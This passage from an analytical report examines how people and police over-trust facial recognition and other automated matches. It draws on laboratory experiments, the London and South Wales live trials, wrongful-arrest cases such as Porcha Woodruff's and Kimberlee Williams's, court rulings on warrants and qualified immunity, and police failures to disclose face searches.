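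Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested whether people who trusted the software more would do better or worse. They gave 160 Americans 40 pairs of faces to judge alone and another 40 to judge with help from a simulated system that was right about 38 of them. Participants knew it was 95 per cent accurate. Their accuracy rose from 82.2 per cent alone to 91.3 per cent with its help. Before using it, they had predicted, on average, that they would reach only 81.5 per cent, so many may have expected to overrule it.

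The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points when using it, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not. People who rated their trust in the system higher than their confidence in themselves also improved more.

People who trusted the system did worse than those who did not on the pairs it got wrong. Without help, both groups judged these difficult pairs correctly about 78 per cent of the time. With the system's wrong answer on the screen, the trusting group was right 53 per cent of the time and the distrustful group 67 per cent. Each person saw only two such errors, and the distrustful group was small, so the exact gap is uncertain. The trusting group was still more accurate overall because the system was right about 38 of the 40 pairs.

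An overall accuracy figure may not show whether the reviewer is checking the software's answers at all. Thirty-seven participants scored 38 out of 40, matching the system's 95 per cent. Eight of them accepted all of its answers, including both mistakes. Another eight corrected both mistakes but overruled two correct answers. The two groups were equally accurate, but only the second would have stopped a false match.

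Fifteen people got all 40 right by accepting every correct answer and rejecting both wrong ones. They had been somewhat better than average at comparing faces without help, and people who did well with the system also tended to trust it. A good reviewer therefore needs to be able to tell which answers to doubt, and suspicion of software is not enough on its own. The benefit of trust is less certain than Carragher's results alone suggest, because Mueller and colleagues found no link between people's trust in artificial intelligence and how much the program helped them. However, their questionnaire asked about artificial intelligence in general, while Carragher's participants were judging the system they were about to use.

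### When it pays to follow the software

Most of Carragher's participants would have done better to accept every answer the system gave, since it was right 95 per cent of the time and they were right 82 per cent of the time on their own. Accepting every answer can fail badly in a police search, because the offender may not be in the set of photos being searched.

Suppose that whenever the offender is in the gallery, the software puts the right face first 95 per cent of the time. If the offender is there in 90 per cent of searches, the top face is right in

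0.90 × 0.95 = 86 per cent

of them. If the offender is there in only 20 per cent of searches, the top face is right in 19 per cent. The software is equally good in both cases, but a reviewer who always accepts the top face would be right most of the time in the first and wrong four times out of five in the second.

Fysh and Bindemann's results give a rough idea of the software's influence in each situation. When the label was "unresolved", students who were told to check the labels accepted 74 per cent of true matches and 31 per cent of false ones. When the label was "same", they accepted 85 per cent and 52 per cent. The table applies those rates to 1,000 illustrative searches in which a reviewer looks only at the top-ranked face.

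| | Top face is right in 900 searches | Top face is right in 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Right leads without a verdict | 666 | 74 |
| Wrong leads without a verdict | 31 | 279 |
| Right leads when the label is "same" | 765 | 85 |
| Wrong leads when the label is "same" | 52 | 468 |

If the top face is usually right, the label produces 99 more right leads and 21 more wrong ones. If it is usually wrong, the label produces 11 more right leads and 189 more wrong ones.

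The balance between the two can be worked out. Let p be the share of searches in which the top face is right. The label adds 0.11 right leads for each search in which the top face is the offender, and 0.21 wrong leads for each search in which it is not. The gains and losses are equal when

0.11 × p = 0.21 × (1 − p),

which gives p = 66 per cent. That treats one wrong lead as no worse than one missed offender. If a wrong lead is five times as bad, because it may put an innocent person in jail, the top face would have to be right in about 91 per cent of searches before the label did more good than harm.

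These thresholds are rough. They come from students comparing ordinary photographs, and a lookalike from a large gallery would probably fool people more often. Police software also does not normally print "same" beside a face, though a high rank or score may have a similar effect. The comparison still shows why good laboratory results do not justify the same deference in a police search.

The participants in Carragher's, Hua's and Mueller's experiments knew how accurate the system was on the kind of task in front of them. A police reviewer doesn't normally know this, and can't work it out from a manufacturer's accuracy figure for people who are in the gallery.

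## Do police officers over-trust machines outside the laboratory?

Most people in the face-matching experiments were students or volunteers with nothing at stake. Police officers have training, supervisors and good reason to avoid stopping the wrong person, so they might check a machine's output more carefully. The most direct evidence comes from live facial recognition, where officers must decide quickly whether to stop a passer-by.

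### Forty-two alerts in London

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, tried out live facial recognition at ten events between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six, which researchers watched from the control room and the street. When a passer-by's similarity score reached 0.55, the system sent an alert to the control room, usually a van. Operators were supposed to compare the two pictures and decide "on the balance of probability" whether they showed the same person. If they thought so, they radioed nearby officers to stop the person and check their identity.

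The researchers analysed 42 alerts.

| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

"On the balance of probability" means more likely than not, so officers who applied that standard well should have had the right person in more than half of their stops. The officers had the right person in 8 of 22 stops, or 36 per cent. Even if all four people lost in the crowd had been on the watchlist, the share would have been 12 of 26, or 46 per cent. With so few stops, chance could account for some of the shortfall. But officers accepted each of the first seven alerts, and six were wrong. They first rejected an alert midway through the third event, when the system had matched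 a passer-by with a much older woman.

These figures have often been simplified. The headline of Thompson (2019), *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, is based on 8 correct matches out of 42, but officers never checked the identity of 20 of those 42 people, and some of them may also have been correct matches. The article also reported that the force attacked the findings of a report it had commissioned, but Fussey and Murray state that their work was independent and externally funded. They also state that the force declined to use its right of reply.

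Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites the trials as evidence that police follow incorrect advice from algorithms, on the grounds that officers judged matches correct three times as often as they were. That comparison has the same problem with the unchecked people. It also counts every attempted stop as a judgment that the match was correct, but officers sometimes acted before anyone had finished judging the match, or after the control room had rejected it.

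At the last event, in Romford, street officers carried phones that received each alert at the same moment as the control room. The phones also displayed possible matches below the 0.55 threshold. At least five times, street officers decided to stop someone, mostly while the operators were still deliberating. They were right twice and wrong three times. The force had intended the phones to provide a second check, but street officers never refused a stop that the control room wanted, and they often overruled its decisions not to make one. When operators in the van disagreed among themselves, they adopted a policy of intervening. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene".

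One of the people wrongly stopped was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, where he was visibly distressed. The control room later judged the match not credible.

Acting early sometimes produced the right result. In Soho, one officer left the van and stopped a passer-by while colleagues were deciding that the age difference ruled out a match. It was that day's only confirmed correct match. In Romford, street officers arrested a wanted person whom the control room had rejected as a match. More careful operators would have made fewer wrong stops but also let some wanted people go.

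Officers acted in haste partly because they trusted the software, but also because they had little time. A person who triggers an alert is walking away, and at Stratford the officers stood so close to the cameras that people reached them within seconds. Radio failures left even less time to think. Supervisors told officers that an alert alone never proved a match, but one supervisor also said that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded". This overconfidence was most common at the earlier events.

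A detective who runs a face search weeks after a crime is under much less time pressure than an officer handling a live match, so detectives may act on a match less readily than the London officers did. But a wrong live match is easier to correct, because the officer needs to know only whether a passer-by is the person named on the watchlist, and a passport can usually settle that. A detective investigating a past crime has to work out whether a named person is the one in the video, which identity documents can't show. Angela Lipps's documents would only have confirmed her name to Fargo's police.

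Even in live use, officers don't always accept identity documents as proof that a match is wrong. Officers in London held Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, for almost 30 minutes after a false alert, according to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*. He had shown them several identity documents, but they repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. He later challenged the force's use of the technology in court.

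### Operators who rejected most alerts

Police in South Wales were much more willing than those in London to reject the system's alerts. *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, by Fussey, Davies and Innes, compared the London trials with the Welsh force's deployments in 2017 and 2018. Around the Champions League football final in Cardiff, the system produced 2,632 alerts, and operators judged only 78 of them, or 3 per cent, credible. The force's watchlist for the final contained photographs of very uneven quality from several countries, which helps explain the large number of false alerts. At its other events, operators accepted 80 of 268 alerts, or 30 per cent.

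Those operators were clearly not accepting every match the machine produced. How often they were right is less clear, because the comparison gives identity check results only for London. The number of false alerts may have affected their decisions. An operator who sees hundreds of bad matches soon learns to expect them, whereas operators at one London event received only one alert in a ten-hour deployment, accepted it and were wrong. But the pattern is inconsistent. At two Welsh concerts with few alerts, operators accepted all six at one and none of the five at the other.

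A reviewer with a candidate list also sees mostly wrong faces, so might become as sceptical as the Welsh operators. But the operators could reject an alert and wait for the next one, while a reviewer with an unsolved crime has one list and a reason to find somebody on it.

### The number plate nobody read

Automatic number plate readers photograph passing cars and compare their plates with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. San Francisco's police knew that the readers made mistakes, so they trained officers to read the plate themselves and confirm that the number was really wanted before stopping a car. *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014), an appeals court opinion, describes a stop that officers made without reading the plate themselves.

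One night in March 2009, a licence plate reader on a patrol car misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's burgundy Lexus. The photograph was too blurry to read, and the officers already had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the number to the dispatcher. The dispatcher confirmed that the plate was wanted, but said it belonged to a grey GMC truck. Sergeant Ja Han Kim, who was nearby, heard this and saw the Lexus pass. He recognised the first three characters of the plate and followed the car. He stopped behind it at a red light with a clear view, but still didn't read the whole plate.

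Once other officers arrived, they stopped Green at gunpoint, and Kim had her kneel and handcuffed her. They searched her and the car before Kim checked the full plate number and learned that the Lexus had never been reported stolen. Green estimated that the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes. Kim admitted that he would have had no grounds to stop her if he had read the full plate.

Kim had assumed that the officers in the patrol car had read the plate. They had never said so, and the department had no rule about whose job it was. Fargo's detectives similarly assumed that West Fargo had searched the surveillance pictures. In both cases, officers thought the information they got from other officers had been checked more carefully than it had.

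The city's lawyers also pointed out that criminals sometimes put stolen plates on other cars, which would explain why the number belonged to a truck. But they were treating a reason to doubt the match as a sign of another crime. The court thought the mismatch arguably called for more investigation and ruled that a jury could find the stop unlawful.

The same court, the Ninth Circuit, relied on this decision in *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), when it refused to shield officers from a lawsuit over another high-risk stop of a suspected stolen vehicle. The San Francisco Police Department told its officers in a notice, *Ninth Circuit Opinion on Suspected Stolen Vehicle Stops*, that believing a car is stolen does not by itself justify a high-risk stop. The later case was about the officers' tactics rather than a plate reader's error, so it does not show whether officers have become better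 at checking the machine's results.

Lawsuits also can't show how often officers read the plate and let the driver go. But Green's case shows that officers can skip even a check that takes seconds and, unlike a second look at two similar faces, gives a definite answer.

### Advice that agrees with the officer

Experiments with Dutch police suggest that officers are selective about which advice they trust. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 officers up to three short scenarios about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officers had to choose which of two places to go to to help seal off the area. An invented AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places.

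The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place most would favour. In the robbery, most favoured the place near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system recommended the favoured place to some officers, chosen at random, and the other place to the rest.

On a scale from 1 to 7, officers' average trust in the recommendation was about 5.3 when it fitted police judgment and 4.9 when it did not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to *confirmation bias*, favouring information that supports what they already think, rather than automation bias.

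However, the difference in trust was small, and trust in even the unwelcome advice was above the middle of the scale. The published article also leaves out a group of officers who received no advice, so it can't show whether the system changed anyone's decision. An officer who followed the system's recommendation to go to the motorway might have gone there anyway.

Selten (2021) had analysed that group in an earlier master's thesis on the same experiment. Across the three scenarios, advice that fitted police judgment made officers significantly more likely to choose the favoured place, while advice against it had no significant effect overall. In the stabbing scenario, however, only 8 per cent of officers without advice chose the less favoured place, and significantly more did so when the system recommended it without an explanation. Some officers therefore apparently deferred to the machine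 against the usual police view. Each group had only about two dozen officers per scenario, too few to rule out deference in the other two scenarios or to be confident about it in this one.

Explaining the recommendation did not significantly change officers' trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), an experiment with retired police officers and members of the public, found that explanations combining text and pictures increased the former officers' trust in a crime prediction system but did not improve their decisions. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) describes the aim as reliance that avoids both stubborn rejection and complacent acceptance.

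Other officials often resist algorithms. Ben Green's review cites evidence that American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants and keep them in jail instead. Rules and working habits also affect how closely people follow algorithms. Selten and colleagues cite research in which Dutch police treated crime predictions as a "helping hand", while German officers were less free to depart from them. But resistance helps only if people reject the algorithm's wrong answers, and Green concludes that people usually override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse.

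### Deferring to a match or defending a hunch

A detective who defers to a face search accepts a name he had no other reason to consider, while one who already suspects someone becomes surer when the search returns that person. The two call for different precautions, since a warning about the software's error rate might help the first but do little for the second, who would be inclined to believe the match anyway.

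The known wrongful arrests began more like the first situation. Nobody in Fargo suspected Lipps before the search, so the officers had no opinion of her for the software to contradict. Even if they resisted unwelcome advice as the Dutch officers did, that would have done little to protect her.

Officers without an opinion don't necessarily do what a machine recommends. In the Dutch burglary scenario, officers who received no advice split evenly between the two places, and advice had no significant effect on the others. But a face search gives a detective a photograph that looks like the offender as well as a recommendation. Once the detective has compared the faces and agreed, the match has become his own opinion.

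From that point, the cases look more like confirmation bias. Once the Woodbridge detective decided that the photograph showed Nijeer Parks, police pursued him despite the physical evidence. In St. Louis, detectives kept questioning Michael Feldman after he pointed to another man. None of the experiments followed detectives from a search to an arrest, so this sequence is an inference from the case records. If it is right, telling detectives to distrust the software may not help once they have looked at the photograph.

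## Why do warrants and courts not stop a bad match?

A detective convinced that a face search has found the offender may still need an arrest warrant from a judge. American police apply for one with an *affidavit*, a sworn statement of the evidence. The suspect usually doesn't know about the application and has no lawyer there to dispute it. The judge therefore sees the evidence as the detective describes it and can't ask about a face search the detective hasn't mentioned.

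In 2022, Quran Reid of Atlanta was jailed for six days over luxury purses bought with stolen credit cards in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. A Louisiana detective had sworn that "a credible source" had advised him to look at Reid. The source was facial recognition software, according to The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024). A judge who reads "credible source" will probably think of a person who knows something about the crime. The case ended after Reid's lawyer pointed out that Reid has a mole on his face and the man in the crime scene picture did not.

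### How a possible match loses its caveats

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars from their accounts. Police obtained warrants for Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. Yu and Wessler describe her case for the ACLU, which is acting on her behalf, so their account gives one side.

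An investigator at the bank emailed a security camera picture to Crimedex, a national mailing list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the picture through facial recognition software and sent back Williams's name and photograph. The investigator then passed the name to the police.

| Who received the name | What they learned about where it came from |
|---|---|
| The bank's investigator | Someone on the mailing list had found a match with facial recognition software |
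| Montgomery County police | The bank had identified Williams "using facial recognition software" |
| Police in the two other counties | The bank had "recognized" Williams, a suspect in Montgomery County's case |
| The judges | Nothing about facial recognition |

Williams's name seemed more reliable as details of the search dropped out. The word "recognized" could mean that a bank clerk knew her. Another county's suspicion of her looked like separate evidence, although it came from the same search. Even Montgomery County's police didn't learn who had run the search or how, so they couldn't tell whether a trained reviewer had chosen Williams or someone had taken the first face on a list.

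Yu and Wessler accuse the police of concealing the software from the court. That is a fair criticism of Montgomery County, whose police knew about it. But Yu and Wessler also say the bank's investigator did not tell the other two counties about the software, so the detectives there may not have known there was anything to disclose.

The detectives compared the pictures themselves and thought the two women looked similar. According to Yu and Wessler, they did nothing to find out whether Williams could have been in Maryland, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. One of the frauds involved a cheque made out to a name unconnected to the accounts, and nobody investigated that name either.

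On 23 June 2021, Williams went with her daughter to deliver food to a military base in Oklahoma. Guards checked her identification, found the warrants and detained her. They had no reason to doubt a warrant signed by a judge, and no way of knowing it rested on a face search. Williams spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma and then in two Maryland counties, and lost her job. After prosecutors dropped the last charges in December, the jail released her without a phone or money, halfway across the country from her home.

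### When an officer is liable

An arrest can be lawful even if the police have the wrong person. A federal judge in Michigan, ruling on Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against a Detroit detective, explained that probable cause requires more than "mere suspicion" but much less than proof of guilt (*Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Levy, 2025). An officer who had good grounds for suspicion does not have to pay damages just because the suspect was innocent.

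A warrant that looks valid normally protects the officer who obtained it. The person arrested can overcome that protection by proving that the officer misled the judge with a false statement or an omission, either deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. Carelessness is not enough. The court removes the false statements, adds the missing facts and asks whether the corrected affidavit would still establish probable cause. If it would, the challenge fails. For Reid's warrant, the court would replace the "credible source" with a face search and consider what other evidence the detective had.

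An officer who violated someone's rights may still have *qualified immunity*. This protects officials from paying damages unless the law was so clearly established that any reasonable official would have known the conduct was unlawful. The person suing usually has to point to an earlier case with similar facts, which is difficult with a new technology because courts have decided few cases about it.

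Settlements also keep the number of decided cases low. Robert Williams argued that a Detroit detective had misled the judge by leaving facts out of the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Detroit settled by paying him and changing its rules, so no judge had to rule on his claim, and later plaintiffs can't cite a ruling in his favour. Nijeer Parks also settled his suit over the warrant in New Jersey.

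### A victim's word in Detroit

These tests can protect an officer even when the arrest was plainly a mistake, as in Porcha Woodruff's case. In January 2023, a man told Detroit police that he had spent several hours with a woman he didn't know, and that a man she knew had then stolen his car at gunpoint. The next day, a woman returned his stolen phone to a petrol station. The detective, LaShauntia Oliver, thought she fitted his description and sent images from the petrol station's camera for a face search.

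The software returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose Woodruff, and two colleagues approved his choice. The police then put her photograph in a lineup, and the victim picked it, saying he had seen the woman in person for hours. Oliver asked whether he was sure, and he said yes.

Oliver applied for a warrant the next day. A police captain approved the application, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed it. There is no record that any of them checked anything beyond what Oliver had written. Police had another lead on the woman, because the man caught driving the stolen car had told officers she was a Facebook friend of his called Trinidad.

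Woodruff was eight months pregnant when officers arrested her on 16 February. As soon as Oliver saw her, she realised that Woodruff was not the woman in the video, which was less than three weeks old. Oliver testified that she told a superior, but that the decision to keep Woodruff in custody was "above" Oliver because there was a valid warrant. Oliver tried to reach the prosecutor, and at a hearing that day she told the magistrate that police had the wrong person. The magistrate replied that only the prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff left the detention centre on bond at seven that evening and went to a hospital, where staff treated her for contractions. She left at about three in the morning. The charges lasted another 19 days. At a hearing on 27 February, a different prosecutor still had no information about a mistake.

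Woodruff sued Oliver, the detective. In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy granted Oliver summary judgment, which ended the case in that court without a trial. A judge can do this after both sides have gathered their evidence if no reasonable jury could find for the person suing.

Woodruff argued that Oliver could have discovered the pregnancy by driving fifteen minutes to her house. Levy replied that the validity of a warrant depends on what is in the affidavit, not on what a better investigation would have found. Woodruff cited no applicable law requiring Oliver to investigate further when Oliver knew of nothing that pointed to Woodruff's innocence. Oliver also could not have deliberately left out the pregnancy, because she didn't know about it when she applied for the warrant.

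Levy's reasoning about Woodruff's tattoo is less convincing. Before Oliver wrote the affidavit, she had looked at a criminal record that listed a tattoo on Woodruff's upper right arm. She had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video, but did not mention the difference. Levy thought the omission might have been negligent, but found that it wasn't reckless and that mentioning the tattoo would not have mattered, because it could have been small, faded or out of sight. Those explanations were possible, although the tattoo turned out to be a large rose. But the magistrate never had the chance to consider them.

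Levy treated the age of the lineup photograph in much the same way. The photograph was eight years old, but another detective had chosen it, and nothing showed that Oliver knew how old it was.

Oliver also obtained a second warrant after she knew Woodruff was innocent. She had kept Woodruff's phone overnight, saying she wanted to use its records to "clear her even more". On 18 February, the day after she returned it, she applied for the phone records and stated that she had probable cause to believe they would provide evidence. She did not mention the pregnancy or the tattoo. A judge signed the warrant, though according to Oliver nobody carried out the search. She may have been trying to help Woodruff, but a judge who read only the application would have thought Woodruff was still a suspect.

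### What the Woodruff ruling left undecided

Levy's ruling did not decide whether a face match and a lineup are enough for an arrest. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), submitted in support of Woodruff, asked the court to find that the search had tainted the lineup by putting a lookalike in it. Woodruff's side told the judge that it was not adopting that argument. Courts normally rule only on arguments made by the parties, so Levy had to leave it aside.

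Levy still called the ACLU's arguments about the technology's limits "compelling". The picture was poor, and the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. Nobody knew whether the woman was in the database, and the court had no evidence of how the investigator had reduced 73 candidates to one. But Levy added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity even if the argument had succeeded, because nobody had identified an earlier case that would have warned Oliver.

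Oliver's case shows the drawback of requiring an earlier ruling. She would probably have been immune because no court had ruled on a similar arrest, and her case did not produce such a ruling either. Woodruff's lawyer, Ivan Land, told Insurance Journal (2025) that he planned to appeal. He also said Detroit had offered to settle before the decision, but that the two sides had not agreed.

### A match with nothing else in Kentucky

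A judge in Kentucky was more willing to hold a detective responsible. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and he alleges that the detective relied only on a face match. ID Tech reported that Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled on 6 November 2026 that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

Meredith also thought there was "good reason" to believe that Osorio's warrant would not have been issued if the detective, Ryan Kilmer, had given "a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion. This is the corrected affidavit test, and if Osorio is right, adding the missing facts to the affidavit would have shown that there was no other evidence against him.

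Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law, but Meredith refused him qualified immunity at this stage.

The ruling is not a final judgment against Kilmer. He had asked the judge to dismiss the suit, and judges generally assume the allegations are true when considering such a request. Osorio still has to prove them, and Kilmer may be able to show that he had other evidence. Woodruff's case was further along, so Levy was looking at documents and testimony.

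The facts also differ. Osorio alleges that the match was the only evidence against him, while Oliver had a victim who said he recognised Woodruff. A court could therefore accept both rulings, holding that a match alone does not justify an arrest but that an officer may rely on a victim's identification unless someone successfully challenges it. The Kentucky ruling does not settle what happens when a witness picks a lookalike whom the software found. Yu and Wessler say such identifications have led to at least seven wrongful arrests. The ruling also leaves open whether a detective can corroborate a match simply by agreeing with it, as the detectives did in Kimberlee Williams's case.

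The judges' views on immunity are harder to reconcile. Levy thought a detective who relied on facial recognition in 2023 would probably have had no fair warning, while Meredith allowed a suit over an arrest in 2024 to continue. But Levy did not have to decide that question, and a match without a witness is a clearer case. Neither decision binds other judges, but Michigan and Kentucky belong to the same federal appeals region, where judges can consider each other's rulings when deciding what the law had clearly established. Osorio's case may therefore help people who sue over later arrests.

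Police guidance already contained the rule that Meredith applied. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025), an association of local governments, advises in its model policy for police departments that facial recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause". A judge has now treated the same principle as a constitutional limit, which matters because an officer who breaks a department's policy does not necessarily violate the Constitution.

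### An arrest without a warrant in Reno

Police don't always need a warrant, and no judge considered the match before Jason Killinger's arrest. On 17 September 2023, the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, mistook Killinger for a man it had barred months earlier for sleeping there, and told police that the man had come back. According to Keyser-Cooper's *Complaint*, filed on Killinger's behalf, the casino reported that its facial recognition software had "positively identified" the trespasser.

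Killinger showed the officer, Richard Jager, valid identification. In body camera footage quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, Jager correctly suggested that Killinger could have "a doppelgänger running around". But he found the two men "strikingly similar", noted that the software reported a 100 per cent match, and arrested Killinger. This Is Reno puts the detention at about four hours, while Futurism reports that he was under arrest for 12.

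In Jager's defense, he was responding to a complaint from the property's owner and had not chosen to run a face search himself. Officers often rely on what shops and casinos tell them about people they have banned. But the casino's identification came from its software, and Jager had documents in front of him that pointed to a different man. The casino's system was outside the police rules on face searches, so there may have been no trained reviewer and no written warning that the match was only a lead.

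Killinger settled with the casino on undisclosed terms, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*. His dispute with the police continued. In pre-trial testimony, Jager apologised and admitted that he had received no training on facial recognition and arrests. Judge Miranda Du then allowed Killinger to add the city to his lawsuit, which does not mean that the city is liable.

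A city is not automatically responsible when one of its officers violates someone's rights. The person suing has to connect the violation to the city's own policies or failures. Killinger's lawyers say that Reno failed to train its officers, and training is the deciding issue for the city's liability according to the headline of Burt (2026), *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

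In September 2025, Reno's police held a training session telling officers that a match alone is not probable cause. Killinger can argue that this training should have happened before his arrest. The session doesn't prove that the city was legally at fault, since departments often improve their training after a mistake, and officers already learn about probable cause in other contexts. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, his lawsuit also alleges that poorly trained officers have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches. Jager's testimony supports the claim about his own training, but one officer's account is not evidence of thousands of unlawful arrests.

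### When nobody mentions the software

Woodruff, Osorio and Killinger could challenge the use of facial recognition because they found out about it, but many defendants never find out. The Washington Post asked more than 100 police departments for records, and 30 provided reports covering more than 1,000 investigations over four years. The Post found that police had routinely failed to tell the people they arrested about the software.

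The most detailed figures come from Miami, where police ran 2,500 searches over the same period. At least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions followed. Only about 1 in 16 of the people arrested learned that police had used facial recognition, though a few more may have known, because the newspaper could not reach everyone. Miami's police said they had sometimes used the software for other purposes, such as finding the social media accounts of someone they had already identified. Those cases involved no uncertain identification to disclose, but the department did not say how many there were.

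In some reports, police attributed an identification to something other than facial recognition. Police in Evansville, Indiana, wrote that they had identified a man from his tattooed arms, long hair and earlier jail photographs, but internal records showed that facial recognition had helped. The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, added an instruction to every search result: "Please do not document this investigative lead."

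Police have given several reasons for not disclosing their use of facial recognition. Coral Springs's deputy chief said that Florida law exempts investigative techniques from public disclosure and that his department would reveal the source if someone asked during a criminal case. A spokeswoman for police in Pflugerville, Texas, said detectives use many databases and don't normally list them all. Other departments argued that they don't have to disclose a match because they never arrest anyone solely on that basis.

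The last argument would be reasonable if the search had only pointed police to fingerprints or phone records that could prove the case on their own. It is much weaker when the other evidence is a lineup. A defence lawyer who doesn't know about the search can't argue that the witness picked a lookalike, or ask who else was on the candidate list. Coral Springs's promise to answer questions does not help much, because the lawyer may not know to ask.

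American prosecutors must give defendants evidence that could help prove their innocence or discredit a witness. Courts disagree about whether this includes information about a face search. In June 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, whom police had identified with facial recognition after an armed robbery, had a right to such information. He had asked for the software's error rate, the full list of possible matches and the qualifications of the person who chose him as the match.

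Arteaga won the ruling, but the New York police, who had run the search, refused to provide the information. Prosecutors reduced the charges, and after four years in jail awaiting trial, Arteaga pleaded guilty to robbery. He maintains that he is innocent and says he took the plea to get back to his two children. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury considered whether the match was right.

Concealing a facial recognition search can also damage a prosecution. After a man was robbed and fatally shot in Cleveland in February 2024, police got a warrant to search the home of a suspect named Tolbert without telling the judge that they were relying on facial recognition, according to ACLU of Ohio. They found evidence there, and prosecutors charged Tolbert with murder, but the trial judge ruled that prosecutors could not use the evidence. They appealed, and the appeal was still active in December 2025,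 so the ruling may not be final. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) compares a face match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough for probable cause on its own.

A harassment case in New York was also dismissed, according to internetcases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case*. Investigators had used the fire department's access to facial recognition instead of the police department's approved methods, and the lineup included a digitally altered photograph of the defendant. The defendant argued that prosecutors had not handed over important evidence about the search.

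After The Washington Post showed its findings to officials in Miami, the police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure in future, but the prosecutor's office would not commit to reviewing the 186 earlier cases. If any defendants in those cases were innocent, they may still not know they have a reason to question how police found them.

Police may also discover a mistake and leave it out of the record. A Reno detective testified that she concluded Jager had wrongly jailed Killinger and that her supervisor then ordered her not to write a report, according to a news summary in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Her testimony became public only because Killinger sued.

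## How common are arrests that rest on a match alone?

Nobody knows how often police arrest people on a face match alone, or how often those people are innocent. The two numbers differ because a detective who skips every other check may still arrest the right person. Researchers could use police files to count the arrests that lacked independent evidence, if officers recorded what they did. To count the innocent people, they would have to find out who committed each crime.

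Someone arrested on a match alone may still be guilty. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four arrests after face matches without independent corroboration, according to documents that The Washington Post obtained. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending when the newspaper published its findings in January 2025. Innocent people sometimes plead guilty, so anywhere from none to all four of those arrested could have been innocent.

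### Fifteen departments out of 23

The Florence cases come from a Post records review, the best American evidence on how often police arrest people on a match alone. The Post used government contracts, media reports and public records requests to identify 75 police departments that used facial recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the remaining 23, spread across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

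The Post did not count an officer's comparison of the photographs, or a witness's choice from a lineup, as independent evidence. Some of these arrests therefore rested on more than a match, and a judge might well have found probable cause. Some departments told the newspaper that officers can tell whether two photographs show the same person. Florence's local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, took a similar view: "We have to allow officers to use common sense and available methods." The experiments on unfamiliar faces give little support to that view.

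The Post's figure of 15 out of 23, or 65 per cent, is the share of departments that made at least one uncorroborated arrest, not a share of arrests. It would be the same whether each of the 15 had made one such arrest in every hundred or fifty in every hundred.

Leaving out the departments with missing or thin records could affect the share. The table shows how low it could be if none of those departments had made such arrests, and how high if all of them had. It assumes that the records of the other eight departments were complete.

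| Group | Departments | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had detailed enough records | 23 | 65% | 65% |
| Shared any records | 40 | 38% | 80% |
| Identified as using the software | 75 | 20% | 89% |

Even the lowest figure means that one in five of the departments identified had done this at least once, so the practice wasn't confined to a few rogue forces. The way departments were selected could have skewed the result in either direction. Those that keep detailed records and hand them over may be better run than the rest, in which case 65 per cent is too low. But the reporters found some departments through news coverage, which may have led them to places where something had already gone wrong. The files may also be incomplete, because an officer may check an alibi without recording it. Some departments denied arresting anyone on a match alone, but declined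 to provide documents to support this.

The 75 departments are also a small part of the total. Clearview AI has told potential investors that 3,100 American police departments use its tools, more than one in six of the country's law enforcement agencies. Hundreds more in Michigan and Florida can search statewide systems, and nobody knows how many do. Some searches don't appear in the records of the department that wanted them. The Washington Post also found that police in Austin and San Francisco got around local bans by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches for them.

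### What British inspectors found

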